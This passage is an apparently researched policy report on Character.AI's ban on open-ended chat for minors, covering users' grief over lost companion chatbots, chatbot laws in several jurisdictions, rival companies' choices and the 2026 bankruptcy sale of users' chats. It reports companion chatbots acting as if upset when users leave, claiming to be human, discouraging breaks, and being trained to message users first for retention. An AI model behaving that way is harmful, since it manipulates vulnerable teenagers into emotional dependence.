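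Koko and ThroughLine may have the most useful records. They could compare how many young people reached them from Character.AI in early November, in the week of the cut-off and in the months after. A rise would be hard to interpret at first, since adding links brings more visitors. It would be more worrying if the number stayed high after the links had been in place for some time, or if the visitors were in more serious trouble.

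National figures on emergency visits would probably be too coarse to show an increase among a few thousand badly affected teenagers. Only a small minority of American teenagers used the app heavily, the number of visits changes with school terms and holidays, and Thanksgiving fell in the same week as the ban.

### Adults who lost a companion chatbot

Researchers have studied several earlier cases in which people lost a companion chatbot or saw it change. Most of their findings concern adults, and users lost something slightly different in each case.

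In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual material. The company responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role play for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. Companions that had previously taken part now replied "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why, or how long the change would last, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention lines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

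De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the change, and found more mourning and more signs of poor mental health afterwards. The earlier posts provide a baseline, which makes this stronger evidence than a collection of sad posts. It still can't show how the typical user felt, because the average post would become sadder if upset people started posting more, even if most users hadn't changed.

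The researchers also surveyed 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit, who rated their relationship with the companion as closer than the one with their best human friend. The participants were about 31 on average, and people who answer a survey on a Replika forum are likely to be more devoted than most users. The finding makes strong grief plausible among such users, but not necessarily among the app's millions of others.

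Soulmate, another companion app, shut down later in 2023. Its closure was closer to what happened to minors on Character.AI because the conversations ended completely. Jaime Banks studied how users made sense of it. According to Lai's (2026) summary of her work in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, people described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death, and coped differently depending on what they thought the companion was. Those who saw it as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to that one app grieved it as an irrevocable death. Some users held digital funerals, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues.

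If teenagers thought about their characters in the same two ways, those who believed that Hero or Daenerys could exist on another platform would have looked for them there after the ban. Teenagers who believed the character existed only on Character.AI would have had no reason to look elsewhere, so they might have been sadder at first but less likely to end up on an app with weaker protections.

The third case is GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users found unusually warm. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 6 and 7 August 2025, but brought it back for paying users within days after an outcry. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts on X that carried the protest's hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users objected to having no choice, and Lai found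 that posts describing this loss of choice more openly were more likely to mention users' rights.

The 27 percent is a share of protest posts, so it doesn't measure how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, and people may exaggerate grief when they are trying to change a company's mind. The protest worked for a while, but OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). That was six months after the posts Lai studied, so her study covers only the first removal.

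These cases make it quite believable that some teenagers mourned their characters, but we can't reliably estimate from them how many did or for how long. A 14-year-old may have fewer other people to confide in than an adult, and less experience of getting over a loss. But a teenager also sees classmates every day and often has an adult at home who can notice that something is wrong. Nobody has followed a group of teenagers through the loss of a companion chatbot to find out which of these differences matters more.

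### A gradual end or a sudden one

None of these studies compares people who lost a companion gradually with people who lost one overnight. The case for a gradual end rests mainly on common sense, since it gives a teenager time to tell someone, finish a story, save the chats and find other company. In one account collected by Namvarpour and colleagues, a user woke to find a chatbot's site down and had a panic attack. Knowing the closing date in advance would presumably help a user like that.

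Ending the chats gradually has its own risks, though, and some come from the characters. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a character that responded as if upset when a user mentioned going away for a while. During the wind-down, many teenagers will have told a favourite character that they had to leave for good. A language model playing a devoted girlfriend could easily respond by begging them to stay, and a teenager could go through that scene every night for a month as the limits shrank. The company could have had characters respond kindly to a goodbye and encourage the user to talk to a friend or parent, but it isn't clear whether it did.

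Whether users think the loss can be reversed may matter more than how quickly the chats end. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 posts closely and found that users who thought a loss was reversible kept trying to repair it, sometimes long after they knew it was hopeless. One user called this an addiction and a "cyclical sequence of pain". Those who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on it and move on. The researchers relate this to ambiguous loss, a term from grief psychology for losing someone who is neither clearly present nor clearly gone.

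Character.AI gave a clear date for ending minors' chats but didn't make clear whether they were over for good. The old chats remained visible, and the same characters appeared in Stories. Anand had also left open the possibility that typed chat would return for minors. That was honest, and some teenagers were probably glad to hear it, but it gave those who were attached to the chatbots a reason to keep checking. The company would have done better to tell minors plainly that chat was over for them until they turned 18, and to announce any change if it came.

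Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found more closure among people who had ended things themselves. One user had set strict rules, with no last message and no replacement character, and had made sure not to face it alone. This sudden end seems to have gone fairly well. The comparison isn't quite fair to companies, because people who decide to leave are often more prepared than people who are told to. Still, Character.AI could have borrowed from this approach by letting each teenager choose a final day before the deadline and write an ending to the story. The researchers have designed screens for such endings, in which the app reviews what the user has practised and encourages them to turn to friends, but these are only illustrations, and the paper doesn't report a trial with users.

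A few weeks' notice with a firm final date seems better than either an overnight closure or months of tapering, at least for most users. The heaviest users needed something different, and they needed it before the others did. When Character.AI limited them to two hours of chat a day on 29 October, it had lists of resources to offer them. It did not release Stories until nearly four weeks later, and its mid-November account of its preparations did not mention Koko or ThroughLine.

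## What the law requires and what other companies chose

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors before any law required it to, and the main American laws passed since then don't require it either. California, Oregon and Washington let minors use companion chatbots but regulate how the chatbots interact with them. A bill in the US Senate would impose a ban as broad as Character.AI's. The British government plans a narrower ban, on chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role play.

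| Rule | Main duties towards minors | Start | Penalty | Closes chat to minors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | AI notice, break reminders, crisis protocol, limits on sexual content | 1 January 2026 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | No |
| California SB 1119 (June 2026 draft) | Default time limits, parental controls, alerts to parents | 1 July 2027 | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | No |
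| Oregon SB 1546 | No simulated romance or emotional dependence | 1 January 2027 | Private suits, $1,000 per violation | No |
| Washington HB 2225 | Hourly reminders, protocols for suicide and eating disorders | 1 January 2027 | Suits under consumer-protection law | No |
| US GUARD Act (a bill) | Proof that each user of an AI companion is an adult | 180 days after enactment | Up to $250,000 per violation | Yes |
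| Australian industry codes | Protection from sexual and other age-inappropriate material | 9 March 2026 | Up to A$49.5 million | No |
| UK plans | Age assurance for sexual features | Not yet set | Not yet set | Only where sexual or romantic role play is the main purpose |

### California's first law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, sixteen days before Character.AI announced its ban. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors.

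The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Character.AI fits this definition. The law exempts bots used only for customer service or similar purposes, simple voice assistants, and video-game characters that can talk only about their game. Hero, the chatbot Juliana Peralta confided in, was based on a video-game character, but on Character.AI she could talk to it about anything, so the exemption would not have applied.

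Some of the duties protect users of every age. The operator must say clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish the details of that protocol, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

The operator has three more duties when it knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the user that they are talking to AI. In a continuing conversation, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. And it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

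These are modest demands. Character.AI's average daily user spent 70 to 80 minutes on the app, so a typical teenager would never have seen a three-hour reminder, and the company had already been showing a one-hour notice since December 2024. The clause on sexual content is also narrow, because a character could write a sexual scene with a 14-year-old without producing an image or telling the child to do anything. Much of the role play that parents have complained about was of that kind.

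The word "knows" weakens the law further. A minor whom the age check misses gets only the general protections. A company that accepts every birthdate without checking it may know about fewer minors than one that runs an age estimation model, and so owe the extra duties to fewer users. The law doesn't define what counts as knowing, so a court may have to decide whether a prediction from such a model qualifies.

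Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, damages of at least $1,000, and legal fees. The minimum would matter mostly to people with small losses, since a family whose child had died would claim far more in actual damages.

SB 243 doesn't explain the under-18 ban. Character.AI's existing protections already covered much of what the law requires, so the company could probably have kept chat open to minors in California with small changes.

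### California's second law and its time limits

California considered something closer to a ban in the same session. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have prohibited offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit exchanges with them. Nobody can show that a language model is incapable of producing a harmful reply, so a cautious company would have had little choice but to exclude children. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products, and promised to work on another bill the next year.

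That became SB 1119, which he signed on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors and requires chatbots to have safety plans and built-in mental-health resources. Operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could be liable if they fail to act. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it also amends the section of SB 243 that contains the notices and crisis protocol.

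Under the late-June draft of California's SB 1119, operators have until 1 July 2027 to limit a child to one hour in a single conversation and two hours a day, and only a parent can change the settings. These details come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that draft, *SB 1119* (2026), and some may have changed before Newsom signed the bill.

Character.AI imposed a limit of two hours a day on 29 October 2025 and abandoned it within four weeks. If the same limit survived into the final law, California will test time limits for longer than the company did. The one-hour limit on a conversation would interrupt more users than the daily limit, though a teenager could presumably start another chat with the same character.

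The draft's default on chat history might do more to limit attachment. Unless a parent agrees otherwise, the operator would have to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours and couldn't let the chatbot draw on earlier ones. Without that history, a character can't easily keep up a relationship with a child, and Character.AI's filters never addressed those relationships. But the deletion would also destroy evidence. Peralta's parents learned what she had told Hero from more than 300 pages of chats, and under this default almost all of those pages would have been deleted before anyone thought to look.

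The draft also bars chatbots from claiming to be human, discouraging breaks or flattering children so heavily that it undermines their judgement. ParentsTogether Action's testers had encountered the first two behaviours on Character.AI.

Parents can also switch off access entirely for a child under 16, and the operator must notify them within 12 hours if the child's account shows a substantial risk of harm. Both measures depend on the parent knowing about the app, and in the draft the alert works only if the parent has linked an account to the child's.

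The bill passed the state Senate 39–0, but a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June draft as too prescriptive and burdensome. Some supporters, including Children Now, wanted a stronger bill.

### The other state laws

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. Far fewer passed. An August copy of the list, Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), shows enacted laws in 15 states, including California, though some cover only narrow topics such as therapy chatbots.

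The companion chatbot laws resemble SB 243. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), all of them require reminders that the user is talking to AI and a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for everyone, while Idaho and Nebraska, like California, require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Most of the laws also restrict emotional manipulation and sexual or romantic exchanges with minors.

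Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon's would change Character.AI's product the most if teenagers still had chat. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* explains that operators in Oregon must prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, which would rule out most of what a character modelled on a devoted girlfriend does. The company could have kept adventure stories and homework helpers open to young Oregonians, but a ban is much easier to administer than deciding, for each character and reply, whether affection has become simulated dependence.

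The states differ on whether and how a company must identify minors. Some require age assurance first. Others apply the protections when the operator knows or should reasonably believe that a user is a minor, which makes it riskier to ignore obvious signs. A third group applies the protections to everyone, so no one has to prove their age, but adults are restricted too.

States usually let teenagers use chatbots but restrict what the chatbots may do with them. There could still be a ban among these laws, since Gluck and Fryc's tracker has a category for laws that bar minors from a chatbot entirely or from certain kinds, such as talking toys.

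### The GUARD Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, with several colleagues, introduced the GUARD Act, the federal bill that would require a ban, on 28 October 2025, the day before Character.AI's announcement. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an amended version on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). Tech Oversight (2026) reports that more than 400 parents had written in support and that Adam Raine's mother and Megan Garcia attended the vote. The campaign group also pointed out that Character.AI was already limiting minors' access, which undercuts any claim that a company can't do it.

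The text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) that the committee reported on 11 May includes both the original bill and the amended one. The original would have required everyone who used almost any AI chatbot to open an account and prove their age, even someone asking for a recipe. The amended bill requires this only for "AI companions". A chatbot counts as one if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and also meets either of two conditions. The first is that it shows lasting affection or takes part in emotional disclosures. The second is that it has a persistent persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

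The bill would clearly cover Character.AI's chat. It probably would not cover Stories, which replaced chat for minors, because the bill applies only to software that accepts open-ended input and Stories guides the user through a plot. ChatGPT is harder to classify because people use the same software for different purposes. Someone who uses it for spreadsheets isn't using a companion, but a teenager who tells it every night about being bullied might be.

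The age-verification requirements are stricter than anything Character.AI does now. On the day the law took effect, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account until it had verified, with reasonable certainty, that the user was an adult. The same rule would apply to each new account. A typed birthdate would not be enough by itself. An identity document would be enough, as would age information from a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system if it was based on such a document. The law also allows other "commercially reasonable" methods, so a company could argue for estimating age from behaviour. That couldn't work at sign-up, because a new user has no behaviour to analyse, so Character.AI would probably have to send every new user to an outside company such as Persona.

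The bill also makes it an offence to offer any chatbot, companion or not, while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill or injure themselves. The amendment raised the maximum fine per offence from $100,000 to $250,000, and did the same for the civil penalty for breaking the age-check rules. A company that skipped the check on 1,000 accounts could owe up to $250 million. Only the US attorney general could seek those penalties. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation, and families would get no new right to sue.

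The GUARD Act had not become law by the end of November 2026. At that time, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted that no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children. Congress also has milder bills before it. The House has passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to remind users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. In August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. If the two chambers compromise, the result may well be reminders and parental controls rather than a ban.

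### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's rules come from codes that industry bodies drafted and eSafety registered. Since 9 March 2026, they have required companion chatbots to protect children from sexual and other age-inappropriate material, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A service can comply by checking users' ages before giving them access to such material, without turning teenagers away. Character.AI went further than the codes require in Australia too, removing chat from its under-18 version there after the regulator found its age checks weak.

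In June 2026 the British government announced that it would ban under-18s from chatbots built mainly for sexual or romantic role play, a step it said no other country had taken. Other chat apps would have to restrict "intimate functionalities" and verify that users are adults before enabling sexually explicit features. *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, notes that further measures were to come and that the government was weighing its concerns about therapy apps.

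The ban itself would probably not apply to Character.AI, because a regulator would struggle to show that romantic role play was its primary purpose. Character.AI presents itself as entertainment, and many of its characters have nothing to do with romance. Critics whom CMS summarises see this as the plan's main gap, because general companion apps can foster emotional dependence through characters that users create. Setzer's Daenerys was one such character. British rules that followed the June plan would have restricted the sexual parts of his chats with it, but perhaps not the rest.

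CMS contrasts this with standards that Britain's Department for Education set for AI products in schools. Under those standards, developers should not imply that software has emotions, cultivate personal relationships with pupils, or use phrases such as "No one else will understand". The standards address attachment far more directly than a rule about sexual content does, but they don't apply to an app that a teenager downloads at home.

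### Meta's pause and OpenAI's restricted version

Meta made a choice similar to Character.AI's about three months later. In January 2026 it announced that teenagers would lose access to AI characters across its apps until it had built a new version with parental controls. The pause covered users who had given a teenager's birthdate and those Meta suspected were teenagers based on its age prediction technology. They kept access to Meta AI, the company's general assistant.

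Meta had less to lose than Character.AI from cutting off teenagers' access to AI characters. They were a side feature of Instagram and its other apps, whereas chatting with them was the main thing people did on Character.AI. Meta also called the measure a pause from the start, so teenagers had reason to expect the characters back. Its engagement practices were still awkward for the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, with the stated aim of improving "re-engagement and user retention".

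Character.AI and Meta both stopped teenagers from chatting with AI characters but left them other ways to interact with AI. Meta's alternative is much closer to what it removed, because a teenager can tell Meta AI about a bad day and get an answer, which Character.AI's Stories doesn't allow. Whether that is safer depends on how Meta AI responds. No independent test of Meta's pause, or of how many teenagers got around it, appears to be public.

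OpenAI still lets teenagers have open-ended conversations, and in August 2026 it launched a restricted version called ChatGPT for Teens. It looks for minors much as Character.AI does, with an age prediction model and appeals through Persona. When their systems identify a teenager, Character.AI ends the chat, while OpenAI continues it with more safeguards. OpenAI had introduced parental controls in September 2025 that let a parent link accounts, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects serious distress.

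This approach preserves homework help, which matters more for ChatGPT than it would for Character.AI. It also requires OpenAI to handle difficult conversations well. In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the chatbot did not reliably advise teenagers in crisis to contact a hotline or a professional in conversations about suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and losing touch with reality.

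Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, but it has also worked with OpenAI. Earlier in 2026 the two jointly proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots, which they dropped after other child-safety groups criticised it. The organisation had also found failures in Character.AI's teen version in April 2025. Its OpenAI rating shows that a large company with a version built for teenagers still had trouble referring suicidal users to help, a step SB 243 treats as basic, a year after it introduced parental controls. The rating can't show how often an ordinary teenager in distress gets a poor answer.

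The ban avoids that failure on Character.AI's own app. But some of the teenagers it shut out will have turned to ChatGPT with their problems, and OpenAI's safeguards now matter more for them than Character.AI's decision.

### The dispute over mandatory bans

Ambrose (2026) argues against bans in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. She accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for regulation, but objects that legislators are copying age checks and bans from social-media law. In her view, these measures cut children off from useful tools without addressing the actual risks, and they inconvenience adults too. She also opposes legal time limits and what she calls the "addiction" narrative.

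Instead, she wants Congress to require phones and computers to offer a "child flag". A parent would set it once on the child's device, and the device would signal to every app and website that the user is underage. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block that content when they detect it. Nobody would have to upload a document or a selfie, and a teenager couldn't defeat the flag by typing a false birthdate.

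The flag would work best for children like Peralta, whose parents monitored her closely and might well have set it. But it blocks only what a service treats as restricted. App stores rated Character.AI as suitable for ages 12 and up until about July 2024, by which time both Peralta and Setzer had died, so a flag on either child's phone would probably not have blocked it. A law would still have to specify which chatbots are for adults, and most of the dispute is about that.

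Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the companies can't be left to make that decision. It wants a legal duty of care, which would require them to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when designing and running a chatbot. They would also have to test for such harm and publish the results. Judge Conway let Garcia's negligence claim proceed on a similar principle, but such a lawsuit starts after someone has been hurt, and the group wants the duty to apply before a product comes out.

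Ambrose prefers parental controls and industry standards, but the group responds that companies can quietly drop voluntary measures. It says large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Those commitments weren't about children, so the figure is only loosely relevant. Character.AI is a closer example, since Anand said within weeks of announcing the ban that typed chat might return. The group also notes that teenagers often use companion chatbots without their parents' knowledge, which is the main weakness of any system that depends on a parent to set it up.

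Ambrose would object that the central term in a duty of care is too vague. She criticises laws with "nebulous definitions of 'harm'", and the research on companion chatbots does little to help companies work out what is foreseeable. The effects that Zhang and colleagues measured were small, and some young people described real benefits. A company that can't tell what a court will later call foreseeable might decide it is safest to exclude minors. Character.AI did so while facing lawsuits from six families, so a broad duty of care could lead to bans even if the law doesn't mention them. Publishing test results would reduce this risk if the law treated good results as evidence of reasonable care.

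The two organisations therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Both want rules for conversations about suicide, and the advocacy group's case for a duty of care doesn't depend on a ban. The GUARD Act's sponsors and bereaved parents such as Garcia most want a mandatory ban. Their best argument is that restricted versions keep failing tests, and that children shouldn't use the product while companies work out how to fix it.

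The strongest practical objection to this is that teenagers barred from one service may move to a less safe one. CMS writes that after Character.AI barred minors, several smaller developers set up services to attract those teenagers and advertised them on social media. It describes these services as quick to build, cheap to run and generally far less safe. CMS names none of them and gives no figures, so the scale is unknown. The account is believable, though, because a small developer can rent a language model and write a few characters in days.

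When one company bars minors, they move to its competitors, which is a stronger argument against a voluntary ban than against a mandatory one. A law would bind the competitors too, and larger ones with assets in the United States would probably obey. Small developers abroad might not, and a regulator would have to find them before it could enforce the law.

### Free speech and privacy

Character.AI could close chat to minors without any constitutional difficulty because the First Amendment restricts the government, not a company's choice of customers. A ban passed by Congress would have to comply with it. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that children have free-speech rights and that the state can't create a new category of speech to keep from them. In 2025 the court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic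 websites to check visitors' ages. The GUARD Act's provisions on sexual material look more like the Texas law, but its ban on AI companions also covers conversations about dragons, friendship and exams, which are closer to the video games in the California case.

The comparison holds only if a chatbot's output is speech, a question Conway left open in Garcia's case. Even if it isn't, a teenager writing to a character is expressing something, and a court might protect those messages. The bill's drafters seem to have expected a challenge. They added a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down part of it.

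The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, acknowledges that the amended bill is much narrower than the original but says it still creates serious problems for privacy, online speech and parental choice. Under the bill, a parent who thinks a 16-year-old can handle a companion chatbot with supervision could not permit it. Anand let his young daughter use one under his account, and the law would be hard to enforce against families who do the same on an account verified as an adult's.

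The group also dislikes the alternative of parental controls. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, criticizes a bill by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz that would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off notifications. Ambrose calls the same bill flawed but praises its emphasis on parents. The opponents of a ban therefore differ on what should replace it.

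The loss of privacy falls mainly on adults. In the worked example of 20 million users, Character.AI's present check would send at most 900,000 wrongly flagged adults to Persona. If the GUARD Act ruled out estimating age from behaviour, all 18 million adults would have to prove their age before their accounts worked again. The bill would require companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it, keep it no longer than they need and never sell it. Those rules would reduce the damage from a leak, but an adult who wants to talk to a character about something embarrassing may reasonably not want any company to hold a copy of their passport. But a universal check would catch many of the 200,000 minors whom the present one misses.

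## Teenagers' accounts and chats in the bankruptcy sale

The ban stopped teenagers from adding to their conversations with characters, but Character.AI kept the existing chats. The company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, so minors could still reread theirs. A year later, that archive was up for sale along with the app. Character.AI has since promised not to transfer any under-18 accounts to the buyer, but it can only withhold the accounts it knows belong to minors.

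### The filing and Disney's bid

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. Character Technologies owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company wanted to sell all or most of its assets. It told users in *An Update on Character.ai* that it would wind the app down if nobody offered to keep it running.

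The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in that notice. In a court application the next day, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it wrote that AI entertainment had proved costly to develop. It said that high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, had left it unable to bring in enough cash.

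Disney had already offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Disney was the stalking horse, the bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. A stalking horse usually collects a fee if another bidder wins, and Disney's was $700,000, according to Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*. In 2025 Disney had demanded that Character.AI stop using its copyrighted characters, as Koebler (2026) recalls in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

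The licence excludes the app and users' chat histories, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). What happened to teenagers' conversations therefore depended on who, if anyone, bought the rest of the company.

### Whether the ban helped to sink the company

In its application, the company gave costs, lawsuits and regulators as the causes of its bankruptcy. The ban's effect must be inferred, and the best evidence is a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, who was chief executive by the time of the filing. Rijo (2026) describes the declaration in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. The table compares its figures with figures from before the ban, mostly from PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

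| | 2025, before the ban | 2026 bankruptcy filings |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 20 million | 12 million |
| Revenue a month | About $2.5 million (mid-2025) | $5.3 million (August) |
| Advertising revenue a month | $0.5 million (July) | $2.5 million (August) |
| Operating loss a month | Not public | $8–9 million |

Revenue roughly doubled while the number of users fell by 40 percent. The company had started showing advertisements in the app in mid-2025 and was also selling more subscriptions. Other income more than replaced any revenue lost because of the ban.

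The fall in users looks worse for the ban, but most of it must have other causes. Before the ban, about 2 million users at most had said they were under 18. Even if every one of them had left, 6 million others would have left too. Some were presumably minors whom the age check identified later, and some adults may have disliked the check or the advertisements. Koebler also describes the company making the product worse in order to save money. (Rijo points out that the declaration doesn't date the 12 million figure, so it may not be a clean measure of the period after the ban.)

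Losing users also saves a chatbot company money, because its computing costs rise with every conversation (PYMNTS, *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship*, 2026). Character.AI's revenue and operating loss imply spending of $13–14 million a month. Rijo puts computing at 45 percent of costs, which would be about $6 million a month, more than the company's revenue. That is roughly 50 cents of computing per user each month, compared with 44 cents of revenue.

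If 2 million minors had been average users, losing them would have cut the company's monthly revenue by about $0.9 million and its monthly costs by about $1 million. Teenagers probably brought in less than average because many don't have a bank card, though Sewell Setzer did pay for the premium version. The saving is uncertain because a company can't always cut its computing contracts as quickly as it loses users. But even if the ban had saved nothing, the lost revenue would have been only about a tenth of the monthly loss.

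A company losing that much needs investors, so the ban could have mattered indirectly through its effect on them. According to Rijo's account of the declaration, the lawsuits and regulators frightened investors away. The ban might have attracted investors by reducing the risk of another lawsuit, or deterred them by cutting off a generation of future subscribers, and the figures don't show which. It probably made little difference either way, because the company's trouble seems to have started before the ban. PYMNTS had reported in 2025 that the company was already exploring a sale or new funding as its costs rose, and Koebler concludes from the filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

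### The bid for the app and its users' data

On 4 November the bankruptcy court approved the rules for the auction, over the states' objections. The rules let Character.AI name another stalking horse for everything outside Disney's licence. On 14 November it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and would take over some of Character.AI's liabilities. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, it would get the app, the AI models, the users' chats and Character.AI's accounts with advertising networks in return.

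Nobody outside the deal knew who was funding the purchase. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that on 19 November Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the backer's name confidential, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy and make it harder for the backer to compete in AI. That is a weak reason when the purchase includes what people told a chatbot about self-harm, because a court can't judge whether a buyer will look after such data without knowing who the buyer is.

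Judge Brendan Shannon let the bid open the auction on condition that the company name the backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Octave Fund I, a venture fund that the firm manages, owns all of Smirks and Pangs, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

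The auction took place on 1 December under Section 363, the part of bankruptcy law that governs such sales. The company announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The company didn't itemise the rest, but some of it may come from the buyer taking on liabilities, as in the opening bid. Disney won its licence for the $20 million it had first offered. Immersive Holdings LLC, the backup bidder, is entitled to buy the app if the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through.

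Neither sale is final. Shannon will consider both at a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

### What the states objected to

The sale as first proposed included the chat histories of all the company's US accounts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). There are more than 21 million of these accounts, including 2.1 million opened by self-declared minors. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, which can give a rough location. Users the company flagged also have a risk score. Anyone with these records could identify the most troubled teenagers without reading their chats.

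In their October notice to the court, the states listed nine conditions for any buyer of the app and its users' data. One was that the buyer should honour the choices of users who had opted out of certain uses of their data, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. Another was age assurance that didn't rely only on a typed birthdate. The company's standard contract for bidders, filed on 5 November, included none of the nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

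*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November. The contract dealt with privacy at more length but gave users little more protection. In it Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about users' consent, its age checks and its treatment of minors, but these expire when the sale closes and don't protect users afterwards. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments of its own. It also wanted a court order that would let the chats move without further consent and free it from liability for anything that happened between users and characters before the sale.

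*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear", a fairly normal demand which broadly means that the buyer gets the property without the old owner's debts or the claims against it. Given the company's legal history, few buyers would accept other terms. After such a sale, a family with a claim over an old chat would have to seek payment from whatever money the bankrupt company has left.

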